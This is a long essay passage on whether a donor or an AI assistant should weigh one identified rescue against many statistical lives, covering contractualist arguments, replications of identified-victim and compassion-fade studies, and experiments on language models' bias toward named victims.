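Parfit's argument is stronger overall, but Taurek's paper still matters to anyone who measures sensitivity to scale. A donor who offers the same amount to save 2 lives as to save 50 has a scale elasticity of 0, whether they are numb to the difference or deny that separate losses add up. Probably few donors have reasoned their way to Taurek's position, but a researcher can't tell from the gift alone whether a particular donor has.

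### One certain death against many small risks

Taurek's six people are all certain to die without the drug. The foundation's choice is different, because nobody can say which residents of the district the cholera programme would save. Philosophers call such people statistical lives, as opposed to identified ones. In *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015) argue that the preference for identified people leads societies to put treatment ahead of prevention.

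On 5 August 2010, a cave-in in Chile trapped 33 miners, and the government mounted a rescue that cost an estimated $10 million to $20 million, or roughly $300,000 to $600,000 per miner. As *Identified versus Statistical Lives* points out, many safety measures would have been more cost-effective, but the mining companies, the government and international donors had not taken them earlier.

This could be bias, but Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues that people sometimes ought to favour the trapped miner. Contractualists like Frick hold that an action is right if one can justify it to each person individually, and most of them don't let many small complaints add up to outweigh a large one. They would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a mild headache.

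It is less obvious what contractualists should say about risk. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains Frick's answer with one of Frick's own examples. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, yet a parent thinking only of one child would very likely choose it. Frick concludes that we should take the "ex ante" view, in which we weigh each person's complaint as it stands before anyone knows the outcome and discount it by the probability of the harm.

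Frick then gives an example about mining. A miner called Jones will die unless we pay for an expensive rescue. The same money could instead make the mine safer for 100 other people, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%.

| | Rescue Jones | Make the mine safer |
|---|---|---|
| People who benefit | 1 | 100 |
| Fall in each person's risk of death | 100 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
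| Expected lives saved | 1 | 2 |

Frick asks us to compare Jones with one of the 100. If the choice were between saving Jones from certain death and cutting a single colleague's risk by two percentage points, everyone would save Jones. Adding 99 more colleagues doesn't give any of them a stronger claim, so on the ex ante view we should still save Jones, even though the safety work would save more lives in expectation.

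Contractualists who judge by outcomes reply that some of the 100 may die, and that those who do would have complaints as strong as his. Rüger notes that this doesn't automatically favour the safety work, since the chance that it saves at least two people is only about 60%. He would take that probability into account rather than treat two future deaths as certain.

The strongest objection to Frick involves larger numbers. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save an expected 20 people, but no individual miner has a stronger claim than before. Frick concedes that the ex ante view "goes too far" here. He would let Jones die if the expected number of people saved were high enough, though that number might be above or below 20, and he justifies this by a separate concern for people's overall well-being. Rüger thinks this leaves the theory with little use, because its defenders can set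 it aside whenever they dislike the result.

Rüger also objects that the view makes too much depend on ignorance. A villain has put 26 hostages in boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25, which will leave those hostages slightly but permanently disfigured. If you can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist will tell you to spare her. Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque and any of the hostages could be in the ordinary one. Rüger scores death as 0, disfigurement as 9.5 and full health as 10. Each hostage's expected score is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, you should therefore let one person die, only because you don't know who it is.

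Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that any version of contractualism offers a workable alternative to aggregation outside unusual cases. Almost all accidental harm comes from ordinary activities that put other people at some risk. Fried argues that many contractualist principles, when applied to these activities, are aggregation under another name, and that the rest would forbid people to do anything. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, is more sympathetic. He thinks ex ante contractualism makes sense of many conflicts between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk, but perhaps can't match all our intuitions about them.

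In the landslide case, Ana and Mateo will die without help, while the cholera programme would save 50 of 40,000 residents, lowering the average resident's risk of death by 0.125 percentage points. By Frick's method, Ana's claim is therefore 800 times as strong as an average resident's. But the programme would save 25 times as many people as the rescue, a wider gap than the 20 to 1 that led Frick to make a concession. A follower of Frick could reasonably choose either option.

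The average risk might also hide large differences between people. Suppose 100 people in the district already have severe cholera, and treatment would remove a 50% chance of death for each of them. The programme would still save 50 people, but each patient's claim would be half as strong as Ana's instead of 800 times weaker. This holds even if the officer hasn't been told their names, provided we discount each claim according to the patient's actual risk of death and not the officer's ignorance. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a change of this kind to Frick's theory.

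Frick's argument doesn't depend on a name, a photograph or a child's voice. Jones has a strong claim because he will certainly die without help, and his claim would be the same if the newspapers had never mentioned him. Contractualism needn't favour dramatic rescues in practice either. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* applies it to the choice between charitable causes and favours the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, a clear case of saving statistical rather than identified lives.

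### What an assistant should still report

A developer can't know which of these views a user holds, and the officer may never have thought about it. But nearly everyone in the debate needs the numbers. Slovic wants feeling to give the figure of 50 meaning, which it can't do if the summary leaves the figure out. A follower of Frick has to divide 50 by 40,000 to find how strong a resident's claim is. Taurek's islanders agree on a policy by comparing how many people each one would save.

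Taurek's view is the hard case for reporting both numbers, because he says of the drug that they "simply do not count for me". A summary that puts 2 beside 50 does invite the reader to compare them. But Taurek objects to letting the numbers decide, and an officer who agrees with him can read both figures and still toss a coin. An officer who would have counted lives can't do so without being told that there were 50.

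The stricter rule suggested earlier for comparisons requires numbers and costs, and these objections don't undermine that requirement. Its ban on describing an option more vividly than one that helps more people is harder to defend. The ban assumes that the larger group should have priority in the reader's sympathy, which Taurek denies outright and Frick denies in some cases. An assistant could also obey it by describing everyone as flatly as the 312 villagers. A better requirement is that an assistant shouldn't give one side all the human detail. If the summary tells the officer about Mateo, it should also describe a child with cholera.

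For readers who care about individual risk, it could add one sentence:

> Without the rescue, Ana and Mateo will almost certainly die, while the cholera programme would cut the average resident's risk of death by about 1 in 800.

That sentence gives the officer a reason to favour the rescue without making the cholera programme look smaller than it is, as long as the expected 50 lives appear beside it. On its own, "1 in 800" would obscure those lives almost as much as the family summary obscured the cost.

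Ana's brother would be in a different position from the officer. Taurek's and Parfit's views both allow him to spend his own $100,000 on getting his sister and nephew out. If he asked an assistant how to do that, a reply giving the price of saving a stranger from cholera would be cruel and unhelpful. If he asked what else the money could do, the assistant should tell him about the 50 people it could save.

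## Does one person's story reduce concern for many?

The argument for proportion supposes that Mateo's story would draw the officer's money away from the cholera patients. Psychologists have studied effects of this kind for more than twenty years, mostly by asking people for small donations to charity. Several of their best-known results shrank or vanished when other researchers repeated the experiments with more people. How much that matters depends on which of three claims the argument needs:

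- People respond weakly to number, so 50 deaths move them little more than 2.
- A named victim raises giving, so an appeal about Mateo brings in more than an appeal about unnamed people.
- A story lowers concern for the many, so someone who has read about Mateo cares less about the 50.

Being moved by one person's story and being indifferent to large numbers can occur separately. A reader might give more because of Mateo's story and still care as much as before about cholera. A reader can also be indifferent to numbers when there is no story.

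### Whether a named victim raises giving

The simplest experiments involved no story. In Small and Loewenstein's *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003), people who had kept a sum of money could share it with people who had lost theirs. Donors knew the recipient only as a number, and they gave more when the researchers had already drawn that number than when they were about to draw it. People asked by letter to donate to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for needy families, also gave more when told that a family "has been selected" than when told that one "will be selected", although they knew nothing about the family either way. Ana and Mateo are already determined in the same way but the 50 cholera patients are not, so a similar effect could favour the rescue even if the assistant removed Ana and Mateo's names.

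In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people at a Pennsylvania university $5 for an unrelated survey, then gave each a letter about Save the Children and an envelope for any money they wished to donate. Some letters had a photograph and description of Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old girl in Mali. Others listed figures on hunger in Africa, including more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi, and a third version had both. The 159 participants gave an average of $2.38 to Rokia when the letter described only her, $1.14 when it had only the figures, and $1.43 to Rokia when it had both.

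In another of their studies, with 121 people, they tried to correct the imbalance by having half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. Without the lesson, people gave $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 to the statistical victims. With it, they gave $1.36 and $1.26. The lesson made people more consistent, but only by reducing donations to Rokia.

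Another 165 people answered either arithmetic problems or questions about their feelings before reading a letter. Rokia received $1.19 after the arithmetic and $2.34 after the questions about feelings, while gifts to the statistical victims hardly changed ($1.54 and $1.45). Small and colleagues concluded that careful thought weakens sympathy for one person without creating any for the many. Their evidence on sympathy was less clear than their evidence on money, because in the study with the lesson, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the figures.

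The two letters also differed in too many ways to show that Rokia's identity was what mattered. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) points out that only Rokia's letter had a photograph, told a story and explained how a donation would help. Her letter was also about a child, while the other listed facts about both adults and children.

Hart and colleagues wrote two appeals that matched almost word for word, except that one described one girl, Rokia, and the other described "girls across the East African country of Kenya". Each appeal came with either a photograph of a child, a map or no picture. They asked 1,085 American adults how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate if they won it. The answers didn't differ detectably between the two appeals, and neither did people's feelings, their support for government aid or their willingness to volunteer.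 The photograph made no detectable difference either.

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) kept closer to the original comparison but used imaginary donations. Whether people read about an identified child or statistical victims explained essentially none of the variation in how much they offered (at most about 0.3%). In the 159-person study, the choice of letter had explained 7%. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists this as a failed replication and lists no other.

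Pooled results are slightly more favourable. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results found a correlation of .05 between identifying a victim and helping. Individual gifts in the study with the lesson had a standard deviation of about $2, so a correlation of .05 would mean a difference of about 20 cents in the average gift. In the 159-person study, the average gift was $1.24 higher for Rokia than for the figures. The pooled effect was more reliable when the researchers requested money and the victim was a photographed child living in poverty who bore little blame. But Hart and colleagues' appeal with a photograph of Rokia met those conditions and raised no more than their other appeals.

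### Publication bias and the early results

Journals have tended to publish experiments that find an effect and to pass over those that don't. This publication bias distorts the evidence most when experiments are small.

Suppose that a named victim raises the average gift by 20 cents. A study like the one with 159 people has about 53 in each group. With a standard deviation of $2, the gap between two groups must reach about 77 cents to be statistically significant on a standard test. A study of that size would therefore produce a significant result only if chance made the effect look nearly four times as large as it is, which would happen in fewer than one study in ten. If journals published only those studies, every effect they reported would be exaggerated.

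Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the pooled results from 2016 with a method that corrects for publication bias. They found moderate evidence of such bias and strong evidence against any effect. The corrected average correlation was .002, which corresponds to less than one cent on the same assumptions as before. The three studies with the most statistical power, one of which had 12,802 participants, also had effects close to zero. Hart and colleagues also cite Lesner and Rasmussen's test of real fundraising letters, in which a letter about an identifiable victim did no better than one with statistics.

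Despite the failed retests, a name and a photograph may still raise giving a little. Hart and colleagues say they could have missed an effect as small as 20 cents. Detecting one four times out of five would take about 1,570 people in each group, more than they had in their whole experiment. But the much larger effect in the original experiments is hard to believe as a general rule, and an argument about AI assistants shouldn't rest on it.

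### One child or eight

A more specific version of the claim holds that a name and a face help only when there is one victim. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, told 247 students at the Hebrew University about either one sick child or eight. An expensive drug would save the one child, or all eight, if donors could raise 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000). This was a careful choice. The total cost was the same in both cases, so a shekel given to the group did eight times as much good, and someone who counted every life equally had reason to give more. The students said they would give these amounts, in shekels:

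| Details in the appeal | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

Personal details raised the average offer for one child, mainly when they included a photograph, but had no effect on offers for the group. Each average comes from only about 30 people, so the numbers are very noisy. Mentioning that the child was two years old seemed to cut the average offer almost in half, but this difference was not statistically significant and no theory predicts it.

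Kogut and Ritov found a similar pattern among another 112 students, who also reported the most distress after seeing one identified child. They then gave 78 students ten shekels each and invited them to donate real money. The students gave an average of 6.37 shekels for one identified child and 3.22 for eight identified children.

In 2019 another team repeated the 112-student experiment with Americans recruited online, 1,835 of whom remained after exclusions. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and said how much of it they would donate. The amount didn't change when the children were identified, or when there was one child instead of eight. There was also no sign of the special advantage for a single identified child. People offered less to children whom the appeal described as Russian than to those it described as American.

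Vivid material may change people's feelings without changing how much they give. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* describes several experiments in which a child's picture, sometimes with a written description, made people more emotional but no more willing to donate. In one experiment, some people read about a hospital's work and others read a letter from parents to their child, who had died of cancer. The letter stirred more emotion but led to smaller intended gifts, perhaps because no donation could help that child. The argument for proportion assumes that readers give more money to whatever they feel more strongly about, but these results make that doubtful as a general rule.

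### What imaginary gifts and $5 limits can show

Defenders of the original findings can argue, with some evidence, that people treat imaginary money differently from real money. Västfjäll and colleagues asked Swedish students about 70 crowns that were imaginary in one experiment and real in another. Students offered more when the money was imaginary, and the gap between their responses to one child and two was also much wider. This suggests that imaginary gifts can exaggerate an effect.

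Hypothetical money can't easily explain the failure to replicate Kogut and Ritov's result, because their first two experiments also used it and found the effect. It is a more plausible reason for the failure to replicate Small and colleagues' experiments, in which people gave away real cash. A large replication with real money would be the best way to test this explanation.

The $5 limit also meant the experiment could not show that giving was proportional to the number of children. In the 2019 retest the average offer was about $3, and in one group more than a third of people offered the full $5. Some of them might have given more to eight children than to one if the limit had allowed it. Even if everyone who saw eight children had offered the maximum, the average would have risen only from $3 to $5 while the number of children rose eightfold, a scale elasticity of about 0.25. The experiment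 could still have shown a fall in giving from one child to eight, or a strong preference for an identified child, because the average could have been well below $3.

Experiments with small sums also mainly test whether an appeal can persuade people to part with a little money they have just received. Many of Small and colleagues' participants gave nothing, so the average donations partly reflect how many people gave at all. The foundation officer has already decided to give away $100,000 of someone else's money and only has to choose where it goes. Nobody in these studies of Rokia faced that kind of choice.

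### Whether help falls as the number rises

Västfjäll and colleagues ran a series of tests of Slovic's idea that compassion may begin to fade at the second victim. In the first, 208 students read about Rokia, about a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or about both. On average, they offered 37.7 hypothetical crowns to a single child and 26.3 to the pair. In a test with real money, 168 students gave an average of 24.5 crowns to a single child and 21.5 to the pair.

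The second result is significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. On the usual two-tailed test, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The evidence from real money that compassion fades with as few as two children is therefore weak.

Västfjäll and colleagues asked 107 students to respond to one, two and eight children in turn, while electrodes measured activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling. Average gifts fell slightly, from 24.9 crowns for one child to 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. Muscle activity also fell, and this decline statistically accounted for the smaller gifts. The researchers concluded that people feel less good about helping when there are more children to help.

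In another experiment, with 131 students, people offered an average of 31.8 crowns for one child and 20.0 for eight unrelated children, but 32.1 for eight children shown in a single photograph as one family. Each average came from only about 26 students, so these figures are uncertain too.

Butts and colleagues combined 95 samples, totaling 13,259 people, and found that larger groups of victims reduced both the intention to help and actual help. People facing a larger group expected to feel less good about helping and thought their help would have less impact. These two factors explained the drop better than any loss of empathic concern did. This is the best statistical support for compassion fade, but publication bias can distort an average of published studies, as the research on named victims shows.

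Slovic thinks that large groups stir little feeling in the first place. Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, proposed instead that people expect a large group's needs to overwhelm them, or helping to cost them a lot, and so suppress their feelings in advance. In a preliminary check, 61 students rated helping eight children in Darfur as more costly than helping one (4.47 versus 3.31 on a seven-point scale).

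They then showed 120 students either one child or eight and told half of them that a question about donating would follow. Compassion was lower for eight children than for one, but only among students who expected the question. In two further experiments, compassion was lower for the group only among people who were good at controlling their emotions or had been told to suppress them. If this account is right, the officer has less reason than an ordinary donor to become numb, because helping more people would cost the officer nothing.

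*Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 120-student experiment with 1,177 American adults and did not reproduce its result. People felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they had read beforehand that they would be asked about donating. They also felt worse after seeing eight. Neither the number of people willing to make a hypothetical donation nor the amount they offered differed significantly between one child and eight.

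The retest had a weakness, because many people didn't believe or notice what the researchers told them about the donation question. About 67% of those who had read that the question was coming expected it, but so did about 59% of the others. Hagman and colleagues therefore grouped people by what they had expected. Those who expected the question still felt more compassion for eight children than for one.

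This result counts against Cameron and Payne's first experiment, though it doesn't test their other two. It also fits poorly with the theory they were criticizing. The account held by Slovic and Västfjäll, who coauthored the retest, predicts less compassion for eight children than for one. This retest and the 2019 retest of Kogut and Ritov were both large, with 3,012 people in total, and neither found a detectable drop in feelings or donations when eight children replaced one. Compassion fade may still occur in some settings, but an assistant's developer should not assume that a bigger number will make readers care less.

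### Whether people respond weakly to number

A flat response is evidence against compassion fade, but scope insensitivity predicts it. In the 2019 retest, people offered about as much when $500,000 would save one child as when it would save eight. Hagman and colleagues did find more compassion for eight, but the number of children explained only about 2% of the variation in people's ratings. Unlike the effect of a named victim, weak sensitivity to number has appeared repeatedly in large experiments, including ones that contradict other parts of the theory.

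The most famous evidence that people's concern barely grows with the number affected is a survey about migrating birds. Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay for nets to keep 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. Between 2,000 and 200,000 birds, the amount people offered rose with an elasticity of about 0.02. The group asked about 20,000 birds offered an average of $78, slightly less than the group asked about 2,000.

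Economists who defend surveys of this kind object to the way this one put the question. It told people both the number of birds at stake and their share of the population, which ranged from well under 1% to about 2%. Someone who cared mainly about the population's survival could reasonably have considered all three losses minor. The researchers also approached people in shopping malls, where answers may be hasty. Better-designed valuation surveys have often found that people will pay more for larger benefits, as Dugstad and colleagues did for renewable energy in Norway. So 0.02 is a poor guide to how people value other things. But the point about populations doesn't apply to cholera, because each death is a loss to the person who dies, however large the district is.

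A related finding about the share of people saved has replicated less well. The students in the experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tended to prefer saving 4,500 refugees in a small camp to saving 4,500 in a large one. In *Numbing or sensitization?* (2021), Ziano, Xiao and colleagues tried to repeat two of the original studies, with mixed results. In three attempts at the first study, participants instead valued saving the same number of lives more when more people were at risk. Since the number saved never changed in that comparison, the reversal isn't evidence against the idea that people respond only weakly to the number an action helps. But because of it, nobody can safely predict how readers will react to a larger background population, such as the 40,000 people in the cholera district.

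In ordinary life, people can respond to the number of victims. In *Compassion for all*, Meier studied the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, where visitors see many appeals side by side. Campaigns that seemed to involve more victims raised more money, although each additional victim added less than the one before. Meier tried to account for other differences between campaigns but may have missed some, because the number of victims was not randomly assigned.

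The claim that people respond weakly to the number affected is the best supported of the three, if "weakly" means less than proportionally. How weakly they respond depends a great deal on the method, and some of the most striking figures come from questions that made the number hard to judge or limited how much people could give.

### Whether a story lowers concern for the many

To test this properly, researchers would give two groups the same facts about cholera, add Mateo's story for only one group, and ask both how much they would give to the cholera programme. Few of the famous experiments use a similar design.

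In the 159-person study, adding figures to Rokia's story lowered gifts to her from $2.38 to $1.43. Adding her story to the figures did not lower giving, since people who saw the figures alone gave $1.14. Neither result is good evidence about whether one person's story reduces concern for many, because the letter with both the story and the figures asked for money for Rokia.

Hart and colleagues ran a better test, with 924 American adults and a fictional charity for women living in poverty. Some people read about millions of single mothers and saw a map. Others also read about one of the mothers, Ruth, and saw her photograph. Further groups read about Ruth alone or about five named women. The groups didn't differ significantly in their answers about feelings, donations, volunteering or support for laws to help single mothers in general. Support for those laws should have fallen if Ruth's story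 had made people much less concerned about the other mothers.

Older research on public policy does suggest that one person's story reduces concern for many. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that Americans supported welfare less after seeing a story about one poor person than after seeing national poverty statistics. One possible reason is that a story about one person encourages the audience to blame that person for being poor. In an earlier experiment by Hart, people who read about the danger to many polar bears supported climate policy more than people who read about the danger to one bear.

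But in those studies the story replaced the statistics, so people may have given the policies less support because they hadn't learned how large the problem was. The family summary has the same fault when it leaves out the cost of saving a life from cholera. An assistant can add the missing facts and still keep Mateo in the summary.

A named victim can even push people towards saving more lives. Västfjäll and colleagues asked 559 students in Oregon to imagine a train leaking toxic chemicals and choose between two plans. The first had an equal chance of causing 60 or 40 deaths, an average of 50. The second had an equal chance of causing 150 deaths or none, an average of 75. About half the students chose the second plan. When the researchers changed its better outcome from no deaths to the death of one named engineer, John Davis, only 34% chose it, and more students preferred the plan with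 fewer expected deaths.

It isn't clear that his name caused the change. Many students had liked the second plan because it might have led to no deaths, and any death would have removed that appeal. The researchers would have needed a version with one unnamed death to tell whether the name mattered. Still, the result illustrates why it matters whose story an assistant tells.

The idea that a story lowers concern for the many is therefore the least tested of the three, and Hart and colleagues' closest test found no sign of it. But Mateo's story could lead to more deaths even if the officer still cared just as much about cholera. Someone who gives Rokia an extra dollar may keep one dollar less for themselves, but the officer has a fixed $100,000, so every dollar moved to the rescue because of the story comes out of the cholera programme. The harm would come from the limited budget, and its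 size would depend on how much money the story shifts. The retests suggest that this is little or nothing on average.

Small and colleagues were wary of removing such stories for a different reason. They granted that money for a single famous victim could often save more people if spent elsewhere, but thought that without such victims people might give less overall. They described a "second best" arrangement, in which a charity puts one child on its poster to raise money for a wider cause. The risk that people will give less is a reason for an assistant to include Rokia in a fundraising letter, but it doesn't apply to the officer's summary, because the foundation will spend its $100,000 whether or not the summary mentions Mateo.

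## Do AI models themselves favour stories over numbers?

Even if Mateo's story barely moves most readers, it could still influence the assistant that writes the summary. Language models are trained on text that includes charity appeals, news features and psychology papers, and may have picked up a stronger preference for named victims than their users have. Researchers have mostly tested for this by giving models imaginary money and recording how they allocate it. Those tests examine how an assistant might choose between the rescue and the cholera programme, which may have little to do with how it would describe them.

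### Sixteen models and an imaginary $5

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) ran ten experiments on 16 models from nine developers and collected 51,955 usable answers. Most of the experiments adapt the human studies by Small and colleagues or by Kogut and Ritov. In the basic version, a model reads that it has just earned $5 for completing a survey and can give any of it to Save the Children. It then reads either about one child, such as Rokia, or the figures on hunger in Africa from the original study, and decides how many whole dollars to give, from 0 to 5. It also rates how upsetting and touching it found the situation and briefly explains its choice.

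In the first experiment, models gave an average of $4.06 to a named child and $3.79 when they saw only figures. Raiyan reports a pooled Cohen's d (the gap divided by the typical spread of the answers) of 0.22. The 2016 meta-analysis of human studies found about 0.10 on the same scale, before any correction for publication bias. Raiyan concludes that models show the effect about twice as strongly as people do.

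The models differed enormously:

| Model | Gift to named child | Gift after figures | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

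Some of these results are shaky. Kimi's is based on 35 answers. GPT-5.2's depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. With almost no randomness, GPT-5.2 gave more to the named child (d = 0.44), but with more randomness it gave much less (−1.57). GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, changed in the opposite direction, from −0.39 to 2.64. The pooled figure of 0.22 is also uncertain. It is hard to reconcile with an appendix that gives 0.24 for the low temperature and 0.10 for the higher one, which supplied three-quarters of the answers.

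The total of 51,955 also overstates the evidence. At the higher temperature, all but one of the average gifts in the first experiment are exact multiples of 20 cents. That would happen if each model saw five versions of each letter ten times and always gave the same answer to the same version. If so, 100 answers from one model contain only about ten separate pieces of information.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller instruction-tuned Llama gave $5 every time, so the task could not show whether they had a preference. When Raiyan excluded these two models in a separate calculation, the pooled d rose to 0.27.

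### What the models may have been responding to

In nine of the ten experiments, the instructions told each model that it was taking part in a behavioural economics study and should answer "as a person would". A model that gave more to Rokia may therefore have been predicting human behaviour. It may even have recognised the experiment and reproduced the published result, since Rokia's letter comes almost word for word from a well-known paper. When Raiyan asked models directly about the identifiable victim effect, they described it correctly about 94% of the time.

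Only Rokia's letter explains what a donation would do, a flaw that Hart and colleagues also found in the original letters. The problem is worse in Raiyan's last experiment, which compared sick children in the United States, Moldova and Mali. The appeals asked for money towards "the medical treatment described below", but the statistical versions described no treatment. The gap was about five times as large as in the first experiment (d between 0.99 and 1.26). Raiyan is the study's only author, and someone else's wording might have produced quite different results.

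Raiyan also argues that instruction tuning makes the preference stronger. A base model has only learned to predict text, and instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests, often by rewarding answers that people like. For Llama 3 70B, d rises from 0.47 in the base model to 1.38 in the tuned one, but the extra amount given to the named child only rises from 86 cents to 99 cents. Most of the increase in d comes from the tuned model's answers varying less, partly because it gave the named child the full $5 every time. The smaller pair of Llama models doesn't help test this claim, because the tuned one always gave $5 and the base one often failed to produce a usable answer. The direct evidence therefore comes from one pair of models.

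In the experiment closest to the foundation's choice, models divided $5 between Rokia and a general fund for a food crisis affecting millions, and could keep any amount. On average, they gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28. They favoured Rokia by nearly two to one even though they could compare the options side by side, which Raiyan counts among the remedies for the effect. However, the prompt didn't estimate how many people the fund would help per dollar, whereas the foundation could compare 2 lives with 50.

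Developers have since replaced most of these models with newer versions. Results that change with temperature and wording are unlikely to carry over unaltered.

### Gifts that shrink as the number grows

Another of Raiyan's experiments varied the number of hungry children from 1 to 3,000,000. The average gift fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million. The elasticity is:

scale elasticity = ln(2.38/3.29) / ln(3,000,000/1) ≈ −0.32 / 14.9 ≈ −0.02

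At that rate, each tenfold increase in the number of children cuts the gift by about 5%. This looks like compassion fade, the pattern that the large retests with people did not find.

The $5 limit, which also restricted the 2019 retest with people, makes the size of this elasticity almost meaningless. If the models had given $3.29 for one child and the full $5 for three million, the elasticity would still have been only 0.03.

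The fall may not be caused by the number of victims either. In the sample wording, a single victim is Amara, aged six, while larger groups are described only by their size, as in "100,000 children". Comparing one child with three million is therefore partly another comparison between a named child and a statistic.

These numbers also count children in need, not children helped, so a consistent donor would give the same amount each time. By that standard, the models that gave less for larger groups made a mistake, while Qwen3-235B and IBM's Granite, which Raiyan says show "total scale neglect", responded correctly. These results don't show how a model would respond if its money saved 50 people instead of 2.

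Raiyan also compared one sick child with eight. When the models read a full description of every child, they gave $3.60 for one and $3.59 for eight. Without personal details, they gave $3.33 and $3.13. The descriptions therefore raised gifts to the group at least as much as gifts to the single child, although in Kogut and Ritov's study they raised gifts only to the single child. If models respond to descriptions of several people, a vivid account of cholera patients could offset Mateo's story when an assistant has to choose.

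A name alone had little effect on the average gift. Adding an age to "a child" raised the average by 38 cents, but then adding a gender, a name and a home town brought it back down to $3.27. The full story raised it again, to $3.62.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many assistants now reason at length before they reply, and it would be natural to expect this to weaken the pull of a story. Raiyan tested the idea by telling models what to think about before they gave:

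| What the model had to think about | Gift to named child | Gift after figures | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| The situation, the gift's impact, how many people it could help and the best use of the money | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| How the victims feel and live | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Lives saved per dollar and cost-effectiveness | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning (the second row) nearly tripled the effect. Raiyan's explanation is that the reasoning becomes more sympathetic as each sentence builds on the emotion of the one before, but the study did not examine the models' reasoning to check. Another possible explanation is that the instruction asks about the gift's impact, and only the letter about the child, Rokia, describes what a gift would do. A model that reasoned carefully about impact would find more to say in favour of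 giving to Rokia, whether or not emotion played any part.

The cost-effectiveness instruction removed the gap, mainly by raising gifts to the statistical victims from $2.83 to $3.23. That is a better outcome than Small and colleagues got by teaching people about the bias, which only lowered gifts to Rokia. The same kind of lesson backfired on the models, which gave the named child as much as before but gave the statistical victims 18 cents less.

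Telling models to be "consistent and rational" and to put money where it would do the most good also left a gap (d = 0.27). It isn't clear why the cost-effectiveness instruction worked when this one didn't. Neither letter gives a cost per life, so the models could not have calculated cost-effectiveness. That instruction may just have signalled which answer was expected. An officer who gives an assistant the same instruction with real costs would be setting a different and probably easier task.

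*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on reasoning alone. In the study, models that reason before answering made more coherent choices and came closer to maximising expected gains, but they also responded more to emotions that researchers induced, either by telling the model that it felt something or by altering its internal activity. In the detailed tests, which mostly used a small model called Qwen3-4B, a model told to feel afraid reasoned from the premise that it was scared and almost never gambled, even when the odds were good.

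Inducing sadness in Qwen3-4B made it give away more in a game where one player decides how to divide some money. But telling it to feel sad or angry had no consistent effect on how much it allotted to people on welfare. These results apply only indirectly to the foundation's case, because nobody tells an assistant to feel sad when it reads about Mateo.

Stronger models may also be less swayed by emotion. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), researchers had models rate how morally acceptable various actions were on a seven-point scale. Negative emotions moved the ratings of the small Llama-3.1-8B by three points or more in over 20% of cases, while ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely moved more than slightly.

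### Why a sad story may not win a loan

In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion to Raiyan's. They had six models use written rules to decide student grade appeals, loan applications and the priority of emergency patients. Under the loan rules, for example, decisions depended on the applicant's credit score and debts relative to income, not personal hardship. Each case came with either an emotional story or a neutral passage of about the same length, such as remarks about the weather.

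Across 12,113 answers, the emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.3 to +2.1). When the researchers changed a fact that mattered under the rules, the models responded correctly about 84% of the time, so they weren't simply giving the same answer regardless of the details.

The main prompts told the models to ignore the story. Chun and Elkins also tested three of the models without that instruction, labelling the story "applicant statement", and again found no clear effect. Approvals fell by 2.7 points, so any effect probably hurt the applicants, but the interval (−5.8 to +0.4) included zero.

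Chun and Elkins describe the models as 110 to 300 times more resistant to emotional framing than people. That comparison is much weaker than the rest of the study, because the study gave its cases only to models and took the human figures from earlier research on other tasks. All the prompts also derive from nine scenarios, so the finding may not apply to every kind of rule.

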